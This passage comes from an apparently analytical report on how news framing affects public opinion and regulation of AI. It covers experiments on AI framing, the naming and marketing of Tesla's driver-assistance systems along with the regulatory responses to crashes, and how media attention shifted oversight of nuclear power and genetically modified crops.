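Negative texts usually have the larger effect, and they also spread further. Reading about AI's electricity use made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, but reading about energy savings did not make them more hopeful. But praise affected support for subsidies more than criticism did. It also made people want AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, while criticism did not put them off. The one-sentence frames of 2020 had equal and opposite effects.

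The subject of the text probably explains part of this, as Brodeur and colleagues point out. The positive paragraph was about buildings, and the subsidy was for heating and cooling buildings. The negative paragraph was about AI in general, so it is unsurprising that it affected general attitudes more. Readers rated the slant of the positive texts above +70 and that of the negative texts below −70, so the two sides were about equally slanted.

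Any asymmetry that remains has two plausible explanations. People may give more weight to possible losses than to equal gains, which psychologists have found in many other settings. Or readers may already have heard the optimistic story so often that one more version adds little. If familiarity is the reason, the asymmetry should shrink as alarmed stories become common, and it should be weakest among people who already follow AI closely. The experiments so far can't distinguish between the two explanations.

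Alarming framing seems to influence general beliefs about AI and support for rules somewhat more than favourable framing does, with perhaps one and a half to two times the effect on beliefs.

Articles praising AI barely reduced readers' demand for regulation in either experiment that measured it. This is evidence against the hypothesis that early praise leads to lenient oversight by changing public opinion. If praise does lead to leniency, it is more likely to do so by keeping regulation off the agenda or by influencing officials directly.

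The negative texts also shifted beliefs about AI's impact four to five times as far as they shifted support for regulation. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because someone who has just read that AI could use as much electricity as Ireland can guess which answer the researcher expects when asked to rate AI's effect on the environment.

### Robots, chatbots and trust

Three German experiments help show how much of an article's slant readers take on. They had no control group, so they can't show whether praise or alarm had the larger effect.

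In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 people one of six short newspaper articles about factory robots that work alongside humans. Half were positive and half negative, and they dealt with jobs, workers' autonomy or safety. Readers recognised the slant immediately and rated the positive and negative articles very differently, especially on how positive and how frightening they were.

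Readers' opinions of the robots differed much less. On a seven-point scale, readers of the negative articles averaged 3.37 when asked whether working with such robots carries significant risks, and readers of the positive ones averaged 3.01. When asked whether the robots increase efficiency, the two groups averaged 4.75 and 4.83 respectively. The difference was larger for perceived risk than for perceived benefits, but it was small for both.

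Brauner and colleagues also argue that alarm changes how people weigh risks against benefits. After a negative article, people who saw the robots as risky gave them less credit for their benefits, as if the risk alone ruled them out. In the county example, a reader who already thinks the fraud software is dangerous might not care that it caught 300 cheats. The evidence is thin because it rests on one interaction between three variables (p = .023), and the same analysis found no reliable change in the weight of risks or benefits taken separately.

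The robot articles also differ in their facts as well as their framing, a limitation of nearly all these experiments. Readers of one safety article saw a forecast of 30% fewer severe injuries, and readers of its counterpart saw a forecast of 30% more. Those forecasts contradict each other, so sensible readers should react to them differently. The two openings about the benefits office are both true of the same three months, so an experiment that gave people one or the other would isolate the frame. Because most AI experiments change the facts too, their results are probably an upper limit on what emphasis alone can do.

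In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (2026), Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger tested how framing affects trust in AI. In August 2025, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other stressed risk. The progress version raised trust in the AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale.

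That figure applies only to articles that described the chatbot in plain terms. In articles that called it precise and objective, or warm and empathetic, the advantage of the progress frame nearly disappeared (about −0.05 and 0.03, respectively). Under the risk frame, describing the chatbot as precise raised trust by 0.48, about as much as the progress frame did. A headline writer who calls fraud software "accurate" may affect readers' trust as much as the reporter who chooses the frame.

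Silva Luna and colleagues then had 868 other people read a framed article about AI and labor shortages before they chatted with a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The frame had no direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. Readers of the risk version were more afraid, and the fear lowered trust slightly, by about 0.05 points. Direct experience may have displaced what people had read, which would reassure anyone worried about misleading coverage. But the article and the conversation covered different topics, so the frame may not have applied.

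### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Some critics argue that news stories about AI causing human extinction distract people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. If so, these stories would weaken oversight of a benefits office. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British.

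Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about catastrophe, another's about present harms and the third's about benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Reading headlines and opening lines is closer to how many people get their news than being required to read 400 words.

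Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which rose slightly (by 0.18) in the first experiment. The second experiment gave the strongest support to the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. People who had seen extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of significance after correction for the many tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

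This is fairly strong evidence about how readers think, but the critics also argue that space and time are scarce. A newspaper that runs an extinction story on its front page has less room there for the 700 claimants, and a parliamentary committee that spends its hearing on runaway AI may not get to welfare software. Showing headlines to individuals can't test this argument, because a person can worry about two things at once.

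### Messages about AI in government

Most of these experiments asked about AI in general, but people judging AI in a benefits office also bring their opinions about the government.

*Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, describes two experiments in Belgium. All participants, including the control groups, read about three uses of AI by the federal government: spotting potholes, predicting which tax returns are fraudulent, and tracking crowds through their phones so that ambulances can get to the right place. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and that it isn't always clear how such programs reach a decision.

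Some groups then read reassurances. In the first experiment, they read that lawyers would supervise the projects, that every decision would be explainable, or that the government would limit the data it used. In the second, they read that a trained civil servant would evaluate every result before a final decision, that staff would check projects for discrimination, or that a tamper-proof log would record who had looked at the data.

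The reassurances made almost no difference to trust in the projects, support for them or willingness to share data. The fairness and security messages may have helped slightly, but Kleizen and colleagues did not consider the result robust. People's existing views predicted their answers far better. People who worried about privacy were consistently less trusting, less supportive and less willing to share data, and those who trusted the government were more willing to share.

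Some participants explained their answers in their own words, and one wrote that an office had withheld benefits because a computer had confused a date for the participant with one for the participant's mother. Reading a paragraph about supervising lawyers is unlikely to outweigh that experience.

The comparison between messages and prior attitudes is not quite fair, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but could only measure the attitudes, which reflect years of experience and probably years of news, among other things. The result suggests that one official statement issued after doubts have surfaced won't win people over, but it doesn't show that coverage has no effect. In interviews, Kleizen and colleagues also found that campaign groups rarely judged a project by its own safeguards and instead generalized from known scandals. A public body may therefore be judged by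 bad press about another body, whatever its own software does.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found larger reactions in a British experiment. Participants read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions, run by people or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency increased trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when participants read that nobody could fully assess the system's decisions, that the government could no longer do without it, or that citizens had no clear way to challenge it.

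These results are compatible with the Belgian ones. Wuttke and colleagues described a risk to people who might not have considered it, while Kleizen and colleagues tried to remove a worry that everyone had just read about. Raising a doubt may be easier than settling one, which would be another asymmetry between alarm and reassurance, but confirming it would take a single experiment with both kinds of message.

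The British finding also suggests that a celebratory story about efficient welfare software can please readers while leaving them feeling that they have less say over how the state treats them.

### Reading the news outside an experiment

Participants in an experiment read what the researcher gives them, while ordinary readers skip most articles and choose the rest, often from outlets they already agree with. The people a story might sway most are perhaps the least likely to open it, so framing should have a smaller effect across a whole country than in an experiment.

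Researchers can usually study the effects of news people choose for themselves only by following them over time. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, followed a representative American panel and found that people's use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed. The coverage may have influenced their support, or people whose interest in AI was growing may have read more about it.

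Real news also contains both sides. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued in 2007 that opposing frames can cancel each other out. The evidence on AI is limited but tends to support this. When Bingaman and colleagues showed people both the optimistic and the pessimistic sentence, support averaged 2.55, close to the control group's 2.50. But the single frames had so little effect that there was hardly anything to cancel, and the average for both sentences did not differ reliably from the average for either one alone. The Belgian experiments, in which everyone read about benefits and doubts before any reassurance, also produced very small effects.

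Readers may rarely see balanced coverage. The conservative and left-leaning American outlets described earlier wrote about different victims of AI discrimination, so a person who reads only one kind sees nearly one-sided coverage every week. Campaigners also test their messages before using them. For FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers tested and refined frames on 8,255 people in the United States between December 2022 and August 2024. Messages refined this way may well be more persuasive than those academics write for a single survey.

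Participants in these experiments answered within minutes of reading, and none of the researchers reported questioning them again a week or a month later. Bingaman and colleagues and Brodeur and colleagues both say that how long the effects last is an open question. An effect of 0.21 that lasted a year could matter in an election, while one that faded within days would matter only if new stories kept renewing it. The two sides of a judgement may also fade at different speeds, as they did in British opinion on genetically modified food. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated AI stories add up or whether later stories have no further effect.

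Finally, nearly all the outcomes are opinions or people's predictions about themselves. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who had read about AI's electricity use expected to use chatbots less, but nobody checked whether they did. Their choice of household appliances was also hypothetical, because they weren't spending any money.

The gap is widest for the people who work with these systems. None of the experiments gave caseworkers flagged claims and measured how many they checked after reading about 300 cheats or 700 innocent people. Researchers who study the names of driver-assistance systems have come closer, because they can observe when a driver who trusts a system too much stops watching the road.

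## How praise for driver-assistance systems affected drivers and crash rules

A driver-assistance system does part of the driving while a person remains responsible for the car. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0, where the person does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lists what each level leaves to the driver. A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed. A Level 2 system controls both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the car watches the road, and the person only has to be ready to take over.

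On an empty highway, Level 2 and Level 3 can feel the same for an hour. The difference matters when the system misses something, such as a parked fire engine, because at Level 2 nothing will stop the car if the driver misses it too.

Tesla's Autopilot, introduced in 2014, is a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. In 2016 Tesla began selling a more expensive option called "Full Self-Driving Capability". By 2021 this option could also change lanes and stop at traffic lights, but it was still Level 2, as Tesla acknowledged in small print and the Los Angeles Times' *DMV probing whether Tesla violates state regulations with self-driving claims* (2021) explained.

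In the usual account, ambitious names and admiring stories lead people to overestimate driver-assistance systems, so they stop paying attention and some of them crash. The crashes bring alarmed coverage, and regulators respond. There is decent evidence that names affect beliefs and that crashes lead to rules. There is weaker evidence that mistaken beliefs about a system lead drivers to stop paying attention, for example by looking at a phone.

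### What the names suggest

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), an IIHS study, provides the best evidence on system names. It used a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers in 2018. Each driver heard two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random, and said which activities would be safe while the system was running. Interviewers did not mention the carmaker or describe what the system did.

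| Name | Carmaker | Thought it safe to take hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 48% |
| ProPilot Assist | Nissan | 33% |
| Super Cruise | Cadillac | 27% |
| Traffic Jam Assist | Audi and Acura | 33% or fewer |
| Driving Assistant Plus | BMW | 33% or fewer |

About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap between Autopilot and the next name is far too large to be due to chance. More people also thought each of the other activities, including reading and texting, would be fine with Autopilot than with any other system. Six percent thought it would be fine to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

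Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet far fewer people thought hands-off driving was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel. The names evidently gave people a poor idea of what the systems could do.

But the survey doesn't show that the word "Autopilot" was responsible. By 2018 many respondents would have heard of Tesla's system from the news, friends or Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. The 48% may partly reflect four years of publicity, which a survey about an invented name would have excluded.

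The U.S. Department of Transportation describes an experiment that tested the effect of framing more directly. Researchers randomly gave drivers one of two trainings on the same Level 2 system. One emphasized how much work the system would save them, and the other emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. The drivers then answered questions and drove the car on a Maryland highway. In a study of this design that the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published in 2020, drivers who got the optimistic training were more likely to believe the system had abilities it lacked. This is good evidence that emphasis alone can mislead drivers, though an instructor's lesson probably influences them more than a newspaper article does.

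### Whether owners misunderstood

Most of the people in Teoh's survey had never used a Level 2 system, and owners may understand these systems better. After Germany's vehicle regulator suggested in 2016 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, Tesla responded with a survey of 675 German owners. The vast majority understood that they had to stay in control at all times, according to Fortune (2016). Tesla commissioned that survey, though, and owners could easily guess the right answer. But in Tesla's own poll in a later California case, about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, according to *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, published by Electrek, a trade site openly critical of Tesla on this subject.

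Among regular users surveyed for IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of those with Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise had the highest share even though its name had misled relatively few people in the telephone survey.

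If names and publicity were the main cause, Autopilot should have led by a wide margin. A simpler explanation is that people stop watching a machine that nearly always works, especially one that lets them take their hands off the wheel. Musk gave roughly this explanation in 2018, when he attributed Autopilot crashes to complacency. In 2021, MIT researchers who filmed Tesla owners found that the owners looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on than after switching it off, but the researchers did not measure what the owners had read or believed.

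The first widely reported death fits both explanations. Joshua Brown's Tesla hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Autopilot had been on for 37.5 minutes of the trip, and Brown had held the wheel for about 30 seconds of that. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that he relied too much on the system and did not understand its limits. But Brown was an enthusiast who often posted videos of hands-free driving, so he may have trusted the car more because of his earlier trips than because of any advertisement.

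The car's design also mattered. Tesla had considered cameras to track the driver's eyes but did not install them, so the system could check only whether someone had touched the wheel. A system with a modest name and the same weak check might be nearly as dangerous.

Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after German objections, but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). This may allow a better test of how the name affects drivers, since researchers could now compare how closely drivers watch the road under each one. They would have to allow for different roads, rules and drivers, so surveying the same people before and after the change would be more useful than simply comparing crash totals.

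### Marketing and journalism

Tesla's marketing went well beyond the name. In May 2018 two consumer groups asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to investigate the company, and the Center for Auto Safety's *Request for Investigation of Illegal, Misleading and Dangerous Statements* (2018) lists examples of its marketing. Tesla advertised "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars" on its website, above a video of a car driving through a suburb. The video opened with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Musk compared the system to an aircraft's autopilot and posted a similar video to millions of Twitter followers.

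Some journalists also exaggerated. In October 2016 NPR ran the headline "Tesla Has Begun Making All Its New Cars Self-Driving", which resembled Tesla's slogan but left out the word "hardware". Tesla had promised equipment that might one day be enough for self-driving, but a reader of the headline would think that the cars could already drive themselves.

Stories that raised alarm about driver-assistance systems also made the mistake of calling them self-driving. The New York Times headline about Brown's death said that he "Died in Self-Driving Accident", and USA Today used "self-driving tech" in a 2018 headline that questioned whether drivers could be trusted with it. Such stories can make readers more afraid of the car while reinforcing the belief that it drives itself. A nervous passenger might stay out of the car, but an owner might conclude only that Brown was unlucky.

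The consumer groups treated these headlines as proof that Tesla had fooled the press. That is plausible for the NPR story, which followed Tesla's announcement closely. It is less plausible for the crash stories, because their writers had good reason to check what the system was.

Liza Dixon, a researcher on driver assistance, coined the word "autonowashing" for this exaggeration, by analogy with "greenwashing". In *Autonowashing* (2020), she used case studies and earlier research to argue that media and marketing descriptions of automation affect what users think a system can do, and later how they use it. Gizmodo Australia quotes her describing autonowashing as the gap between "media and marketing's presentation" of vehicle automation and what it can do without supervision. Her definition combines media and marketing, which makes sense for a driver who hears both but doesn't help anyone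 work out how much each contributed.

Marketing probably contributed more than news coverage did. Tesla chose the names of its driver-assistance systems and put them on its website and on an option that cost buyers thousands of dollars. Owners therefore kept seeing the names long after they had forgotten any article. Regulators could act against advertisements but not headlines, so the official record contains far more about Tesla's statements than about reporters', and it would look much the same even if the press had done a good deal of harm.

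In an experiment, Anania, Rice and colleagues (2018) gave people positive or negative information about driverless vehicles and asked whether they would ride in one. Positive information made them more willing and negative information made them less willing, which is consistent with framing experiments on AI in general. But these people were imagining themselves as passengers, and a question about willingness to ride can't measure how fear affects a driver's attention. Alarmed coverage might be useful if it made Level 2 drivers a little more afraid and they watched the road more carefully as a result.

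### What came before each official response

The order of events gives some idea of whether coverage caused a response, although coverage and official investigations often start from the same crash.

| Official response | What came first |
|---|---|
| Arizona suspends Uber's tests, March 2018 | A death, then a widely shown video |
| US regulator orders crash reports, June 2021 | Crashes and heavy coverage, before reliable data |
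| California suspends Cruise's permits, October 2023 | A crash, then a dispute over what Cruise disclosed |
| Tesla recalls two million cars, December 2023 | Crash data from a federal investigation |
| California rules on "Autopilot", December 2025 | Complaints from consumer groups, then press attention |

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was supposed to drive itself while a paid operator supervised, so it was not a driver-assistance system. But the operator failed in the same way as an inattentive Level 2 driver. The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at a phone.

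Arizona had welcomed Uber's cars in 2016, after California insisted on permits. Eight days after Herzberg's death, and shortly after the police released video from the car, Governor Doug Ducey called the footage disturbing and suspended the company's tests. The NTSB did not publish its final report until November 2019, so the publicity came before the technical analysis, and it seems to have hastened the governor's decision. But Uber had already stopped its tests voluntarily, and Ducey might well have acted on the death alone. The case also gives modest support to the idea that early enthusiasm leads to lenient oversight, since the NTSB listed Arizona's weak supervision among the factors that contributed to the crash.

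In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or more advanced automation. Before this Standing General Order, the agency had received few timely notices, and these were inconsistent from one manufacturer to another, according to Ballard Spahr (2023), a law firm's account of the order.

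The press had run many alarming stories about Tesla that spring. After two men died in an April crash in Spring, Texas, a local officer said that nobody had been in the driver's seat, but the NTSB later found that the driver had been behind the wheel and had been drinking. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Reviewing Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2021) reported that in May police arrested a man who had ridden in the back seat of a moving Tesla in the San Francisco area, and that another driver died in California after posting videos that apparently showed hands-free driving.

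These stories probably affected the order's timing more than its content, because NHTSA already had more than 20 investigations of Tesla open and a new administration had taken office in January. The order let regulators learn about crashes without waiting for news reports or lawsuits.

The original order covered crashes in which the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and it required the most serious ones to be reported within a day. NHTSA amended it in 2023, mainly to clarify the procedure, and again in 2025. The 2025 version extended the one-day deadline to five days, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Some had speculated that the Trump administration would repeal the order, but Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that it kept its basic structure, with lighter duties. NHTSA also announced plans to make the order permanent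 before it expired in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. Industry's wish for less paperwork explains the later amendments better than any change in the tone of the news.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 crashes at scenes with parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall on December 5, according to its recall filing. The Washington Post published a long investigation of fatal Autopilot crashes after that date, a few days before the recall, so the article does not appear to have forced it. Earlier coverage may have encouraged NHTSA to continue, but its investigation began with crash data. When the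 agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It promptly opened another investigation into whether the update was enough.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information and that its cars were unsafe.

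A law firm that Cruise hired to examine its conduct concluded that executives had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision. They told reporters and officials about the other driver but did not plainly disclose the dragging. Alarmed coverage, or the fear of it, thus contributed to the secrecy that led to Cruise losing its permits. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of reports required by the 2021 order, without which the omission might have been only a public relations problem.

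Complaints about the name "Autopilot" came long before any American ruling. Consumer Reports asked Tesla to drop it after Brown's death, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (2019). Consumer groups wrote to the California DMV in 2018, and a Munich court ruled in 2020 that Tesla had misled German buyers. The DMV began its review only in May 2021, amid stories about hands-free stunts. The Los Angeles Times broke the news of the review.

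The case then moved so slowly that the Los Angeles Times questioned the delay in *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also claimed a constitutional right to use them. If a court accepted the implicit-approval argument, a regulator that did not object during years of admiring coverage could lose the power to do so later.

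An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025, and the DMV adopted the judge's findings that December. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were both misleading, but the agency reduced the judge's proposed penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot". Tesla replied that no customer had come forward with a problem, according to Dataconomy's *Tesla is given 60 days to fix deceptive Autopilot marketing* (2025). The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla avoided a suspension by no longer using the term in its California marketing. Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV had never proved anyone was confused.

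Lawsuits over crashes proceeded during the DMV's case but did not prompt it. In August 2025, four years into the DMV's review, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash.

In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that California buyers could not sue Tesla as a class over its self-driving claims, because they could not show that all of them had seen the statement in dispute. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide whether the statement was false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Researchers on news effects face the same problem, since it is much harder to show that a particular person read a claim and acted on it than to show that it was published.

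### Ordinary crashes and automated ones

Carmakers object that crashes involving automation get far more coverage than ordinary ones, and they are right about the amount. Human drivers killed more than 6,000 American pedestrians in 2018, and few of those deaths made national news. The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test vehicle that year, was reported around the world.

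The American Automobile Association found that 78% of drivers in early 2017 would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. That share fell to 63% at the end of the year, rose to 73% in spring 2018 after Herzberg's death and another fatal Tesla crash, and was still 71% a year later. The timing suggests that the crashes and their coverage undid much of the earlier gain in confidence, although the surveys had no control group. People may also have generalized from one company's test car to every kind of automation, including driver-assistance systems that work differently.

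However, heavy coverage isn't necessarily disproportionate. Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles by then, and American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of at least one death in Uber's testing was about 3%. A single death can't establish a rate, but it was reasonable evidence that something was wrong with Uber's program, and the NTSB's findings supported this.

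Neither reporters nor companies have the figures to settle such arguments about driver assistance. NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes, but not how many miles people drive with each system on. Cars that automatically send data to their maker also produce more complete crash reports, so a maker with better data can appear to have more dangerous cars. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes misclassified Level 2 systems as fully automated ones, and the reverse. Publicity can also increase the number of reports, an effect called stimulated reporting.

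Favorable claims have the same gap. After a fatal crash in March 2018, Tesla announced that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%. About a month later, NHTSA said it had not assessed whether Autopilot was effective. The figure came from comparing cars with and without the system, and did not account for whether drivers were using it.

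## How coverage of biotechnology affected who regulated it

Driver-assistance systems are only about a decade old, and regulators are still working out how to treat them. Genetically modified (GM) crops have a longer history. Scientists were asking for oversight of genetic engineering by 1975, shops were selling GM food by the mid-1990s, and by 2000 the United States and the European Union were treating much the same crops in opposite ways. Researchers have also sorted decades of newspaper articles about these crops, so coverage can be compared with rules over that time.

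Much of this research is about who makes the decisions. A body that listens only to scientists and companies will probably write different rules from one that also hears from consumers, campaigners and opposition politicians. If coverage can move a decision from one body to another, it can change the rules without changing regulators' views.

### Policy monopolies, policy venues and nuclear power

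The idea comes mainly from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. In their terms, a policy venue can be an agency, a congressional committee, a court or a state government. *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory (Cairney, 2011), quotes their two conditions for a policy monopoly, or control by a few insiders. There must be an institution that limits who can take part, and "a powerful supporting idea" that goes with it. That supporting idea might be that the technology is a national asset, or that the subject is too technical for outsiders.

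People who lose in one venue can look for a more sympathetic one, which Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping. Framing matters because venues respond to different arguments. An expert agency may dismiss an ethical complaint that a congressional committee would hold a hearing on.

Nuclear power is Baumgartner and Jones's main example. In their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), they recalled that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter". At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and a friendly joint committee of Congress supervised the commission. Public attention then faded, and the commission, the committee and the electric utilities handled the details among themselves. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, describes how this arrangement broke down.

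From the late 1960s, scientists disagreed in public about reactor safety and local opponents organized. During the 1970s, negative articles about nuclear power began to outnumber positive ones. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to carry out its own environmental reviews of new plants, and reactor licensing stopped for 18 months. The next year the commission began long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, where critics accused it of silencing doubters on its staff. The hearings drew national coverage and damaged the commission's credibility. Congress abolished the AEC, and a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission started work in 1975. Congress also abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island.

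The sequence fits the theory, but the effect of coverage is hard to isolate. The court based its ruling on a new environmental statute. In 1971 President Nixon appointed a new AEC chairman, who told the industry not to expect the commission to fight its battles. Licensing reviews were already getting longer before the ruling, and Benson says the data cannot establish what caused the delays. Press attention probably mattered most in the cooling hearings, where it helped turn a dispute among engineers into a question about the agency's honesty.

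The new scrutiny lengthened licensing. Construction permit reviews averaged 14 months before the court ruling and 33 months for applications that arrived after it. Benson describes a 1979 study by Cohen, which found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Even so, objections about accident safety were associated with delays of about 11 months. Opponents could lose most of the arguments and still get the agency to look harder at safety. Benson found that when the review of an operating license took 1% longer, the reactor later had about 0.4% fewer reportable safety incidents a month. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence that the extra time was useful.

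### From technical stories to political ones

*Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) presents a model of how oversight of a subject stays with an expert agency or moves elsewhere. It starts with a new technology that an agency already oversees. The companies and scientists who do well under the agency want to keep it in charge, so they discuss the technology in technical terms such as test results, approval procedures and market prospects. Science and business reporters cover it but struggle to make it dramatic, because research has no clear ending and one approval looks much like the next. Few articles appear, few outsiders take an interest, and the agency continues to oversee the technology.

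Opponents who fail to persuade the agency have a reason to start stressing ethics, unknown dangers or political conflict instead. They also look for a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. If it gets enough coverage, editors assign the story to political reporters, who are more numerous, get more space and like a contest with a winner. Ethical arguments appear mostly on the opinion pages, since news reporters try to look impartial. Elected politicians get involved, and larger changes become possible. Eventually Congress or the White House settles on a solution and leaves the details to an agency, and attention falls until the next event. Bigger news can push the story aside at any point.

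In the imaginary benefits office, a dispute about the software's error rate would probably stay among auditors and technology reporters, but a family who lost their home after the software wrongly flagged them could take the issue to the county council.

Nisbet and Huge tested the model on 767 articles about plant biotechnology, which they took to be nearly everything the New York Times and the Washington Post published on it from 1978 to 2004. They scored each article on nine frames, giving a frame 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was present and 2 if it dominated or appeared in the lead. The five technical frames were new research, scientific background, policy background, markets and patents. The four dramatic frames were ethics, scientific uncertainty, political conflict and public opinion.

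| Period | Main events | Articles | By science writers | By business reporters | By political or general reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1987 | US regulatory framework | 86 | 38% | 14% | 1% |
| 1988–94 | First product approvals | 99 | 23% | 11% | 12% |
| 1995–97 | Rise of the seed company Monsanto | 33 | 15% | 27% | none |
| 1998–99 | Trade dispute and protests | 139 | 15% | 25% | 1% |
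| 2000–02 | StarLink contamination | 305 | 9% | 32% | 12% |
| 2003–04 | US trade case against Europe | 105 | 4% | 40% | 2% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the total also includes opinion pieces, foreign reporting and articles by writers whom Nisbet and Huge could not classify.

Policy background was the most consistent frame, averaging 1.48 in the earliest period and at least 1.0 in four of the six periods. Political conflict started at 0.22 and never rose above 0.63, while ethics started at 0.02 and peaked at 0.38. Both frames were stronger in the same two newspapers' 2001 coverage of stem cell research, which ran to nearly 500 articles. Conflict averaged 1.02 and ethics 0.62, and political and general reporters wrote a quarter of the coverage.

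Some of the figures fit the model badly. Scientific uncertainty, which Nisbet and Huge count as dramatic, scored 1.17 in the earliest period, higher than in any later one. Political reporters scored 0.51 on the conflict frame, barely above business reporters' 0.46, and they wrote more about policy background than business or science reporters did. Assigning the story to political reporters would apparently have changed the articles less than the model predicts, though it might still have produced more of them.

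Dramatic coverage can also be celebratory. In 2000 the race to map the human genome got about twice as many articles as plant biotechnology, and reporters covered it much like a sporting event. Nisbet and Huge argue that this attention helped win support for federal funding, so drama can help a technology's backers as well as its critics. Media attention to ethics peaked in 2003 and 2004, when President George W. Bush urged Europe to accept GM crops for the sake of hungry people in Africa.

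### The quiet American decision of 1986

By the mid-1980s, American regulators faced a potential controversy over biotechnology. Companies wanted to test engineered organisms in open fields, opponents had sued, residents were protesting in California, and the House of Representatives had held hearings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also challenging the authority of the National Institutes of Health, which had overseen the research until then.

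The Reagan administration settled the matter in 1986 with a framework that created no new regulations. It divided biotechnology among the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture. These agencies would judge a product by its characteristics, regardless of how the company had made it. A tomato with an inserted gene would be regulated like any other tomato unless it differed in a way that affected health or the environment.

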